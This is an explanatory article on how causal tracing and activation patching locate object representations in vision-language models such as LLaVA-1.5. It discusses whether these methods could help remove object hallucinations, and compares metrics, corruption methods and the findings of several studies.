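# Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Vision-Language Models, and Whether It Allows Hallucinations to Be Edited Away

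## What vision-language models and object hallucinations are

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Most VLMs combine an image encoder, which turns the image into vectors, with a large language model, which predicts the next word of a text. VLMs sometimes describe objects that are not in the image, an error called object hallucination. Causal tracing is a family of experiments that change a model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) to find out which ones carry information about an object. Some researchers hope that knowing where a model represents objects will let them remove hallucinated ones there.

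### How an image reaches the language model

LLaVA-1.5, an open model used throughout this research, has the most common design. It resizes the picture to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into a grid of 24 × 24 patches, 576 in all. CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, then produces one vector per patch. The encoder can pass information between any two patches, so a patch's vector may also contain information from elsewhere in the picture.

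A small network, the projector, then converts these vectors to the size the language model takes as input. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single trained matrix $W$. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes the conversion as $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$, where $Z_v$ is the encoder's vectors and $H_v$ is the converted ones. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead, which improved the model's scores in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). The 576 converted vectors are the image tokens. They come before the text of the question, and the language model processes both as one sequence, even though image tokens don't correspond to words in its vocabulary.

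The number of image tokens limits how precisely anyone can locate an object. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), InternVL3.5 merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one token, leaving 256 tokens. Each token therefore covers more than twice as large a share of the picture as in LLaVA-1.5. Object image tokens are the image tokens that cover the object in question, and object word tokens are the text tokens that name it.

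Inside the language model, each token has a hidden state, a running vector to which every layer adds. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $f_i^l$ the output of its MLP block. The attention block gathers information from other tokens, through several attention heads that work in parallel. The MLP block transforms each token separately. "Component" will mean one attention block, one head or one MLP block in one layer. Since each block's output is a separate term in the sum, an experimenter can replace one term, leave the rest of that layer alone and watch what happens downstream.

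In the language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In LLaVA the image comes before the question, so the hidden states of the image tokens are the same whatever the user asks. Any computation specific to the question has to happen at the text tokens. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt, where an output matrix, $W_U$, turns the final hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every word in the vocabulary. On a yes/no question, the answer depends on whether "Yes" or "No" has the higher logit.

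Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision feeds the image to the language model through cross-attention instead of adding image tokens to the text sequence. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a cross-attention layer added after every fourth ordinary layer of the language model, where the text tokens attend directly to the image encoder's vectors. In the 11-billion-parameter version, 8 of the 40 layers are of this kind, according to *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). A finding such as "the object image tokens matter in layer 20" therefore has no direct counterpart in this model. An experimenter can only change the encoder's vectors or the information the text tokens have taken from them.

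### Object hallucination and two ways of counting it

An object hallucination occurs when a model says that an image contains an object that is absent. For example, a user shows the model a photograph of a desk with a laptop and no mouse and asks "Is there a mouse in the image?", and the model answers "Yes". *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that captioned a photograph without a bench "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". Models also make the opposite mistake and deny that an object is present when it is plainly there. Some papers count both errors as hallucination, which makes their results harder to interpret.

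The standard yes/no benchmark is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. It asks "Is there a … in the image?" six times per picture, three times about objects that are present and three times about objects that are not. Its three splits differ in how they choose the absent objects:

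- The random split picks any objects that the picture lacks.
- The popular split picks the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset and missing from this picture.
- The adversarial split picks the missing objects that most often appear together with those in the picture, such as a mouse beside a laptop.

Each split has 3,000 questions about 500 pictures. The full benchmark draws on three photograph collections and has 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

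In the desk example, the real objects are a laptop, a cup and a chair, and the adversarial questions ask about a mouse, a keyboard and a book, which are absent. One model answers "Yes" to all three real objects and to the keyboard. Its accuracy is 5/6, its precision (the share of its "Yes" answers that are right) is 3/4, and its recall (the share of real objects it answers "Yes" to) is 3/3. A second model answers "No" to all three absent objects, but also to the cup. Its accuracy is also 5/6, but its precision is 2/2 and its recall is 2/3. Only the first model hallucinated, which accuracy alone does not show.

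CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach and colleagues, measures captions that the model writes freely. It has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The caption with the bench mentions three objects (woman, phone, bench), and the bench is false. Another model described the same photograph as a woman talking on a cell phone, which mentions two objects, both real. Over the two captions, the object-level score is 1/5, or 20%, and the caption-level score is 1/2, or 50%. The two scores can differ widely when captions are long, because one false object among many real ones is enough to count the whole caption as hallucinated. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*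 (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for LLaVA-1.5 without any edit, 14.6% of object mentions were false and 51.1% of captions contained a false object. CHAIR checks only the 80 kinds of object that annotators labelled in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, and its scores also change with the wording of the prompt.

### Three possible causes

A false "Yes" about the mouse could have at least three causes. The encoder's vectors for the desk may not distinguish a mouse from a shadow, in which case no later layer can recover the difference. The image tokens may contain the evidence, but the language model may not use it. Or the language model may use the evidence, but a learned association between laptops and mice, which often occur together in text, may outweigh it.

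The encoder fairly clearly matters. *Beyond Language Priors* (September 2026) swapped the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B and found an average POPE accuracy of 82.2% with a weaker encoder and 86.4% with a stronger one. But denying real objects also lowers accuracy, so these figures don't show how many false "Yes" answers a better encoder prevents.

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, attribute object hallucinations to the language model. They took the questions from POPE's random split that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested its CLIP encoder alone on them, comparing the encoder's representation of the image with that of the phrase "A photo of a …". This comparison gave the right answer 83% of the time, and they concluded that the encoder can detect the objects.

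The conclusion is poorly supported for absent objects. If "present" is the positive class, as is usual for POPE, the published accuracy, precision (83.7%) and recall (98.3%) imply that the object was present in about 82% of these questions. Most of LLaVA-1.5's errors were therefore missed objects, and a test that always answered "present" would have scored almost as well as the CLIP test. In the remaining questions, where LLaVA-1.5 had named an object that was not there, the CLIP test made the same mistake roughly 85% of the time. This suggests that either the encoder was at fault or the similarity threshold was too lenient.

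Tasks other than yes/no object questions have made it easier to show that visual evidence can reach the language model without determining its answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compared hidden states for a normal picture, such as a yellow banana, with those for an altered version, such as a blue banana. If failures came from poor perception, the two sets of states should be closer together when the model gets the colour wrong. They generally were not. The ratio of the distances in successes and failures stayed between 0.81 and 1.20 in all ten models, and in LLaVA-1.5-13B the distance was larger in the failures. This distance shows that altering the picture changed the hidden states, but not that later layers could have read the colour from them. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) reports a related problem in reasoning tasks, where four models perceived the relevant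 evidence but failed to base their decisions on it.

One reason to think language habits cause hallucinations is that models often invent common objects, or objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture. In four VLMs from 2023, Li and colleagues found that the ten most frequent COCO objects made up between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects in an average picture. In pictures with a dining table, the ten objects that most often accompany one made up 56% to 66%. Ren and colleagues found that when LLaVA-1.5 answers wrongly, its probabilities are closer to those it gives without an image (a divergence of 0.46, against 1.20 when it answers correctly). A strong language habit would explain this, but so would a failure to use visual evidence.

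*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) tests this more directly by changing the linguistic expectation while keeping the visual evidence the same. It uses 500 pairs of texts that express the same visual cues but make different completions likely. Weakening the expectation could change a model's final decision even though its answers to separate questions about the visual evidence stayed the same.

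Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, tried to separate the causes for yes/no object questions. They generated 124 scenes, each with an unusual object present and a typical object edited out. One test crops the picture around the present object to check whether the model recognises it when it is easy to see. The other keeps the full picture but adds a sentence to the prompt that contradicts it with growing certainty ("I suspect", "I believe", "I am certain"). The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored higher than the 7-billion version at recognising cropped objects (78 against 68) but lower at resisting the added sentence (14 against 22), so the two weaknesses need not improve together. However, the cropping test covers only objects that are present, and resisting a user's false claim is different from resisting a bias learned in training.

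How best to edit the model depends on what causes the hallucination. Amplifying the image tokens cannot recover evidence that the encoder never captured, but it might help if the language model underuses good evidence. If the cause is a strong learned bias in the language model, weakening the components that promote the false answer may make more sense.

### What causal tracing asks

Causal tracing identifies which internal activations change a model's answer when an experimenter replaces them. The basic operation, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another, typically from a run on the intact image into a run on a damaged one. Repeating this over layers, tokens and components shows where the information behind the answer travels. An attention map shows how much weight one token gives to another when an attention block gathers information. It may show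 that the last token attends heavily to the patches beside the laptop, but it does not show what information passed between them. Nor does it show whether the answer would have differed without that information, since later blocks may not use what an earlier one added, or may cancel it. Finding this out requires an intervention; Neo and colleagues, for example, also blocked attention between chosen tokens and measured how often the model's answer became wrong.

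Researchers often combine such interventions with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix $W_U$ to a hidden state from an intermediate layer to get a distribution over words. Jiang and colleagues apply it to image tokens to see how much probability a word such as "mouse" gets at each patch and layer. Even when the lens gives a word high probability, the model may not use that word for its answer.

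A causal trace of a real object can start from the image patches the object occupies. A hallucinated mouse has no such patches, and the model may produce it somewhere else. Where does a VLM represent an object, and does knowing this help remove a hallucinated one?

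## How to run a causal trace on an image question

A causal trace compares three runs of the same model on the same question. Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a laptop, and the question is "Is there a laptop in the image?" In the clean run, the model receives the intact photograph and answers "Yes", and the experimenter saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model receives a damaged version of the photograph, and "Yes" becomes less likely. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that the experimenter overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. If "Yes" becomes likely again, the restored activation contained information from the photograph that the rest of the model could use.

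### Choosing the questions and the places to restore

The model has to answer the question correctly in the clean run. Restoring clean activations pushes the model back towards its clean-run answer, so if it had wrongly said there was no laptop, a successful restoration would bring back that error. In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 500 COCO photographs and asked only about objects that were present. They told the model to answer in one word, so that the prediction at the last token determines the whole answer.

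Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) built the first tracing tool for a VLM in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. They adapted a method for tracing facts in text-only models to BLIP, an older VLM that gives one-word answers. They used the same kind of selection, tracing colour questions because BLIP got 80% of them right. BLIP scored 26% on location questions and 3% on counting questions, partly because its answers were formatted differently from the answer key, for example as digits instead of number words.

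*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) uses a stricter rule, keeping a question only if the model answered it correctly on the original image and wrongly on the damaged one. Unless the damage makes the model do worse, there is nothing to restore. But all these rules restrict a trace to cases where the model succeeded, and a false "Yes" about an absent mouse may have a different cause.

Next, the experimenter decides whether to restore the output of an attention block, the output of an MLP block, or the whole hidden state. Restoring the hidden state usually has a larger effect because it includes what all the earlier layers added. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers and uses 576 tokens per image, so testing all three options at every image token in every layer would take 55,296 patched runs for one photograph.

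Li and colleagues made this manageable by restoring tokens in seven groups:

- image tokens that come before the object in the sequence, as a comparison group
- object image tokens
- image tokens that come after the object
- text tokens near the boundary between image and text
- object word tokens
- text tokens late in the prompt
- the last token

Restoring two kinds of block and the hidden state at each of 32 layers, for every token group, takes 672 patched runs per photograph. These runs show which restorations help, by layer and token group. The groups differ greatly in size, so a high score for the object image tokens partly reflects how much clean information the experimenter put back. For example, a laptop that fills a fifth of the picture covers more than a hundred image tokens, while the last token is a single vector.

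### Scoring a restoration

Liu and colleagues score each run by the difference between two logits at the last token:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{correct answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{incorrect answer})$$

The indirect effect of component $C$ in layer $L$ is the amount by which restoring it raises this difference:

$$\text{IE}(L, C) = \Delta_{\text{patched}}(L, C) - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}$$

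The total effect, $\text{TE} = \Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}$, measures how much the damage cost in the first place. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the share of the loss that the component brings back. Li and colleagues calculate this share from the probability of "Yes" instead, and call it the recovery rate:

$$\text{RR} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

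A value of 0 means the restoration had no effect, and 1 means it restored all the lost probability. The two questions below use invented numbers.

| Invented example | Clean P(yes) | Corrupted P(yes) | Patched P(yes) | Gain from patching | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.60 |

For the laptop, the damage lowered the probability by 0.62 and the restoration raised it by 0.31, a recovery of half. The recovery is smaller in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals the logit difference if "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers. The clean, corrupted and patched values become 2.442, −0.847 and 0.447, so the recovery is 1.294 / 3.289, or about 0.39. The steps from 0.30 to 0.61 and from 0.61 to 0.92 are equal in probability, but the second is larger in log-odds because log-odds change faster as the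 probability approaches 1. Recovery rates measured in probability therefore can't be compared with those measured in logits.

The cup example shows how the ratio can fail. Damaging the picture lowered the correct answer's probability by only 0.05, so a small gain of 0.08 gives a recovery rate of 1.6, as if restoration had recovered 160% of the loss. The gain is about a quarter of the laptop's, yet the rate is more than three times as high. Averaging the two rates gives 1.05, which suggests complete recovery. Adding up the gains and the losses before dividing gives a more sensible 0.39 / 0.67, or 0.58. Researchers can also leave out questions where the damage had little effect. Wang and colleagues' rule helps exclude these questions but doesn't catch them all, since a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 also changes the answer. In their own score, they avoid the problem by reporting the rise in the correct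 answer's logit without dividing it by anything.

A rise in one logit can also mislead, because a component that raises "Yes" and "No" equally would score well without affecting the answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend the logit difference partly because such a change cancels out. They tested different ways of doing activation patching on text-only models of up to 6 billion parameters.

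Their other reason is that probability can miss components that work against the correct answer, which are the ones someone trying to remove hallucinations would most like to find. In one of their tasks, the model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". After corruption, the average probability of the right name was only 0.03, and because probability cannot fall below zero, no restoration could lower that average by more than 0.03. An attention head known to hurt performance on this task scored −0.022, which was too small to stand out from the other heads, but the same head did stand out when they used the logit difference.

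The choice of score can change where an effect seems to be concentrated. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and compared the effect at the subject's last token with the effect at its middle tokens. The last token's total effect was 4.33 times as large when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times as large when they measured the logit difference. Readers of a VLM's causal trace would therefore need to know which score produced it.

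### Ways of damaging the picture

The type of corruption determines what information a trace can detect, because restoring an activation only matters where the clean and corrupted runs differ. Li and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the pixels of the whole photograph before the image encoder processes it, which degrades all the visual evidence for the answer. In the desk example, that evidence includes the laptop and also the desk and chair, which make a laptop more likely. An activation could therefore score well because it encodes the office setting rather than the laptop.

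Other researchers add the noise after the encoder, to the image tokens or the equivalent vectors. This kind of trace shows how the language model uses the image vectors, but not how the encoder produced them. Liu and colleagues added noise with three times the standard deviation of the clean image tokens, and accuracy fell to about 50% in all five of their models. But a model that answered "No" to everything would also score 50% on a balanced set of yes/no questions. On the questions where "No" is correct, the noise would barely reduce such a model's performance, and the recovery rate would become unstable. It is safer to check the drop in performance on each question.

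Palit and colleagues' tool for BLIP draws one noise factor per image from a normal distribution around 1 and multiplies all 577 image vectors by it. They tried noise strengths from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions, with ten runs each, and chose a strength of 5. Restoring an activation is trivial when there is too little noise, and no single activation can repair the answer when there is too much. The average recovery did not fall smoothly as the noise grew, and it was negative at a few settings, so a trace that uses noise should be repeated at several strengths.

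*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) uses two real photographs that differ in one concept instead of adding noise to an image. For example, the clean image shows a puppy lying on grass, the corrupted image shows a goat lying on grass, and the question offers the correct animal and a wrong one as answers. This measures the information that distinguishes a puppy from a goat. Information the photographs share, such as the presence of an animal, is the same in both runs, so restoring it has no effect.

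The method, called NOTICE, takes its pairs from three existing datasets, which cover scenes, states of objects and facial expressions. The backgrounds in a pair can still differ, so a restoration may bring back information about the background as well as the object. The researchers argue that this matters little because image encoders recognise objects in many settings, but such encoders may still pass on background information. The researchers also tried making the second image with a generative model, for example by changing the sand under a seated man into a chair. The resulting maps looked much like those from real pairs, although the generator sometimes added errors such as extra fingers. NOTICE restores activations at text tokens only, so it can't show what the object image tokens contribute.

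V-SEAM limits the change to one region of the photograph. A language model proposes an alternative, such as green instead of red. A segmentation model then outlines the object, and an image editor repaints it. The edit can change the object itself, one of its attributes or its relation to another object. Wang and colleagues inspected the results and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or had extended outside the region.

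Even a clean pixel edit affects image tokens outside the edited area, because the encoder passes information between patches. V-SEAM restores only the tokens it identifies as corrupted, so any effect on the others remains. What the trace follows also depends on what replaces the object. If the editor turns the laptop into a book, the trace follows whatever distinguishes laptops from books. Painting bare desk over the laptop makes the trace follow the difference between an object and no object, which better suits a question about whether an object is present.

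### Does noise distort the result?

The main objection to noise is that it may put the model in a state that did not occur in training, where its components no longer function as usual. The trace would then show how the model responds to noise.

Zhang and Nanda found some signs of this in text models when they compared adding noise to word embeddings with swapping a word for a similar one. In the task about John and Mary, certain attention heads copy the right name to the output. On intact sentences, these heads give that name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a swap, they attend to the other name in the same way. After noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, which suggests that the noise disrupted their normal function. Restoring an earlier set of heads that guides them repaired the answer fully after a swap, but only about half as well after noise.

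Noise and swaps also produced different maps. On factual prompts, the peak in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps, though in some arithmetic tasks swaps gave the sharper peak. Golovanevsky and colleagues cite Zhang and Nanda as showing that noise can produce "illusory" results, but Zhang and Nanda only called such results conceivable and said they were not dismissing the findings from noise.

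For images, the most direct evidence is Golovanevsky and colleagues' comparison of paired images with Gaussian noise. The MLP blocks of BLIP and LLaVA-1.5 had effects in the early and middle layers with paired images, while only the last layers stood out with noise. Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer the pairs because the maps match earlier work on text models and their own experiments that swapped words in the question. This agreement is encouraging, but nobody knows the correct map for these models, so we can't tell from the comparison which method is right. Noise also doesn't always give the strongest effects in the last layers. Li and colleagues used noise on pixels and found strong effects in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5.

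Image pairs and region edits still seem the better choice when suitable ones exist, mainly because it is clear what they remove. However, they can also put the model in unusual states, because every patched run combines activations from two different pictures, and that mixture may never occur in normal use.

### Damaging an activation or blocking a route

Restoring one activation in the damaged run tests whether that activation is enough to bring back the answer. An experimenter can also damage one activation in the clean run to test whether it is necessary for the answer.

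Restoring a component and damaging it can give different results. Suppose two attention heads both copy the evidence for the laptop to the last token, and later layers need only one copy. Restoring either head brings "Yes" back, but damaging either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the evidence. A component that scores highly in a restoring trace may therefore be a poor target for an edit that removes something. If later layers instead need a different piece of evidence from each head, restoring one head does little to bring "Yes" back, but damaging either one loses it. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoration and left the comparison for later work.

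V-SEAM restores whole blocks to find important layers, then damages individual heads by replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in that layer. A head is harmful if replacing its output makes the correct answer more likely. Wang and colleagues chose this approach partly because restoration may overlook harmful components, and they later used the head scores to adjust the model. One weakness of the replacement is that the average may be an unusual output for the head being replaced.

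Attention knockout, the blocking test that Neo and colleagues used, cuts a connection between tokens and leaves their contents alone. In each attention head, the last token gives each earlier token $j$ a weight

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where $s_j$ measures how well token $j$ matches what the attention head is looking for. Setting $s_j$ to minus infinity for the object image tokens makes their weights zero, so in those layers the last token can't read from them directly. If the answer then fails, the connection mattered. Li and colleagues summarise the outcome of Neo and colleagues' test as evidence that VLMs extract object information in their middle to late layers.

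Knockout doesn't require altering the image, so there is no need to choose between noise and edits. But the remaining attention weights still have to add up to one, so the last token also receives more from every other token. Knockout can also miss a route that visual information takes to the last token. If the word "laptop" in the question has already picked up that information, the last token can get it from there, and blocking the image tokens will have little effect. Knockout also doesn't show what the MLP blocks do with the information.

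### Windows of layers and the cost of a trace

Restoring a single layer often has only a weak effect, so some researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the same MLP layers one at a time and adding up the effects. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers.

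Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers can have a larger effect than restoring single layers. Restoring the whole window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, and the layers may do something together that none of them does alone. In either case, the effect can only be attributed to the window as a whole. A peak labelled "layer 15" in a trace with ten-layer windows might come from any combination of those ten layers, which is too imprecise for someone planning to edit layer 15. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

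Liu and colleagues make a similar comparison for components that needn't be neighbours. For a set $\mathcal{P}$ of components $C_1, \dots, C_k$, they subtract the separate effects from the joint one:

$$\text{Interaction}(\mathcal{P}) = \text{IE}(\mathcal{P}) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{IE}(C_i)$$

If all the effects are positive, a negative result means the components carry overlapping information, and a positive result means they have more effect together than separately. If some effects are negative, the sign is ambiguous, so Liu and colleagues rely mainly on a version that uses absolute values.

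The time a trace takes depends on how many places the experimenter tests, because each restoration needs its own forward pass, a full computation from input to answer. Li and colleagues ran 672 restorations on each of 500 photographs, or 336,000 passes for each model. Liu and colleagues restored only attention and MLP outputs, without separating token groups, which takes 64 passes per question in a 32-layer model. They report 2 to 18 hours per model for 1,000 questions on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor. But at their reported 1.8 to 18 seconds per question, the same work would take only half an hour to five hours, so the running time is uncertain. Either way, a laboratory with one such processor can run the trace.

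Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the score $\mathcal{M}$ is to every activation at once. The estimated effect of restoring activation $a$ is

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})^{\top} \, \nabla_{a}\mathcal{M}$$

with the gradient $\nabla_a \mathcal{M}$ taken in the corrupted run. This assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the two values, which is less likely to hold when they are far apart. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, checked the estimates against real patching in two robot-control models built on VLMs. The estimates were close in one model and unreliable in the other. Attribution patching is therefore most useful for choosing which places to test with real patches.

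### Where recovery is almost automatic

Some restorations succeed regardless of how the model processes the object. In a model like LLaVA, the picture reaches the language model only through the image tokens. If an experimenter restores all of them at the input to the first layer, the patched run is identical to the clean run, and the recovery rate has to be 1. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) shows this with video questions. Shuffling the frames lowered the smallest Molmo2 model's accuracy from 72.8% to 54.5%, and restoring the image tokens at the first layer returned it to exactly 72.8%. The other Molmo2 models and PerceptionLM also returned to their original accuracy.

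Restoring only the object's image tokens doesn't guarantee that the model's original answer returns, but it nearly does when the image was corrupted by editing that object, because it puts back most of what the edit removed.

Restoring the last token's hidden state after the final layer reproduces the clean answer by definition, because that state determines the logits. A map of hidden states will therefore nearly always show high recovery for the last token in the final layers, as well as for image tokens in the first layers. The layers in between are more informative. If restoring the image tokens stops helping after some layer, the later layers no longer read the decisive information from them. If restoring the last token starts to help at about the same depth, the information has probably moved there. Traces of single attention and MLP outputs are less prone to this built-in recovery,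 since each restores only one of the many terms that add up to the hidden state.

The early BLIP results may partly reflect the same effect. Palit and colleagues restored one token at a time in the part of BLIP that processes the question, and only restorations in the last of its 12 layers had a large effect. They suggested that vision may not matter until the end, or that the last layers may override what earlier ones contribute. BLIP's design suggests a third explanation, because its question tokens receive image information through cross-attention. After a restoration in an early layer, the following layers add information from the noisy image again and can corrupt the restored state. This can't happen after a restoration in the last layer, because no layers follow it in that part of the model.

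Qwen3-VL, a more recent model, has a similar complication. It takes features from three intermediate layers of its image encoder and adds them to the image tokens inside layers 0, 1 and 2 of the language model, a design called DeepStack. An experimenter who restores the image tokens at the input to layer 0 has restored only part of the visual information, because the model then adds features from the corrupted input on top. Rahman measured the consequences for the 4-billion-parameter version:

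| Run of Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frames in the correct order | 70.3% |
| Frames shuffled | 56.8% |
| Shuffled, image tokens restored at layer 0 | 68.7% |
| Shuffled, image tokens restored at layers 0 to 2 | 70.6% |

The added features only partly undid the layer-0 restoration. A gap of 1.6 points remained, which closed once Rahman restored all three layers. The 8-billion-parameter version behaved almost identically. The gap was larger on a task about the direction of movement.

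Corrupting the pixels is safer than adding noise only to the image tokens at layer 0, because the damage then also reaches the features added after that layer. If those features stayed clean, the model could recover some of the picture from them. Liu and colleagues traced Qwen3-VL-8B with noise at layer 0 and report accuracy near 50%, so any clean features were not enough to keep the answers correct in that case.

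## Where traces find a recognised object

In LLaVA-1.5, information about a recognised object starts out mainly in the image tokens that cover it and reaches the last token around the middle of the language model. Several research groups have found versions of this pattern, but they disagree about which layers matter most and whether the information goes straight to the last token or passes through the words of the question first.

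### From the image tokens to the last token

The noisy-photograph trace by Li and colleagues gives the most detailed map. They ran it on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, an older Alibaba model, and describe the same patterns in both.

For hidden states, the strongest effects shifted from the image tokens in layers 0 to 10 to the last token in layers 18 to 31. Part of this shift is expected because recovery is nearly automatic in the first and last layers. The depth of the change, around layer 14 of 32, is more informative. The paper plots the recovery rates but doesn't list them, so the locations of the effects are clearer than their sizes.

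Restoring attention outputs had the strongest effect at the last token in the middle layers, so the evidence for the answer probably reaches the last token there. As a check, Li and colleagues measured the last token's attention across 3,000 questions. Its attention to the object's image and word tokens rose sharply around layer 15. Attention weights alone are weak evidence, but here they agree with the restoration results.

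The MLP outputs had effects in three stages. For the question "Is there a laptop in the image?", restoring them helped:

- in early layers, at the image tokens that cover the laptop
- in middle layers, at the word "laptop" in the question
- in late layers, at the last token

Li and colleagues interpret the stages as a progression from local visual features, to a combination of image and word, to a representation suited to the answer. The trace supports the order of the places but gives little evidence about what each one encodes. The recovery rate at the laptop's image tokens could be equally high whether those tokens encoded "grey rectangle with keys" or "laptop". Li and colleagues then used the map to choose which signals to strengthen.

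### How much the object's own tokens carry

Neo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5 needs the object's tokens by replacing them with the average image token from 50,000 other photographs. They chose pictures with fewer than four labelled objects, where the target was small and appeared once. They kept a picture only if the model normally recognised the object but failed to when noise covered it, which removed cases where the model could guess from the surroundings.

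They then asked the model to describe the picture, to answer "Is there a … in this image?", and to complete a reply beginning "It is a" to an open question such as "What is on the bed?". The percentages below are the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

| Image tokens removed from LLaVA-1.5 | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
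| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and one ring of neighbours | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Tokens with the highest gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The score for "Yes" was most sensitive to the high-gradient tokens, so they are a demanding comparison. Register tokens are background tokens with unusually large vectors, and earlier researchers thought these tokens might summarise the whole picture. Removing the object and its neighbours did more damage than removing a slightly larger number of high-gradient tokens, which suggests that the information is concentrated in and around the object.

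When Neo and colleagues removed only the tokens that cover the object and left the ring of neighbours in place, the model still answered "Yes" 85% of the time. The encoder had probably already passed some of the object's information to neighbouring patches.

The LLaVA-1.5 results may rest on few pictures. The filtered collection had 4,318, but the published percentages for the first two tasks are all multiples of 1/39 or, for random tokens, 1/41, which would fit a test on about 40 pictures. The yes/no results for LLaVA-Phi, a related model built on a different language model, fit a sample of nearly 500 and show an even clearer gap. Removing the object's tokens and their neighbours changed 86% of its answers, compared with 27% for 40 high-gradient tokens and none for 40 random ones.

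A larger study reached the same conclusion. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, tested 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on InternVL3.5-8B. They asked each model to list the objects in the picture, choosing from COCO's categories. Removing the object's tokens, about 8% of the total, cut the share of objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B named from 58% to 19%. Removing the same number of random tokens left it at 57%. For InternVL3.5, removing the object's tokens cut the share from 83% to 33%.

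The order of the image tokens hardly mattered for naming objects. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all of them at the input to the language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B named 62% of the objects, compared with 58% before. The tokens therefore seem to carry an object's identity in their contents, regardless of their order.

Neo and colleagues also used the logit lens to find when an object's name becomes readable at its image tokens. In 170 photographs with larger objects, an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to its name at the best layer for each picture. That layer was 25.7 on average, well after the depth at which Li and colleagues found the shift to the last token. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from a different family, only 6.5% of the image tokens decoded to the name.

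The name may therefore become readable at the patches after the last token has already received most of the information it uses. A readable word can also be irrelevant to the output. When Neo and colleagues applied the lens to a picture of apples, it produced numbers at background tokens, as if the model had stored a count there. Removing those tokens did not change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the lens afterwards. The same caution applies to the object maps that Jiang and colleagues made with the logit lens.

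### Straight to the last token, or through the question?

Neo and colleagues used their 100 open questions to test whether the last token reads the object's image tokens directly. They blocked its attention to the object and one ring of neighbours:

| Layers with attention blocked | Performance left |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100% |
| 5–14 | 99% |
| 11–20 | 90% |
| 15–24 | 82% |
| 21–31 | 89% |
| All layers | 67% |

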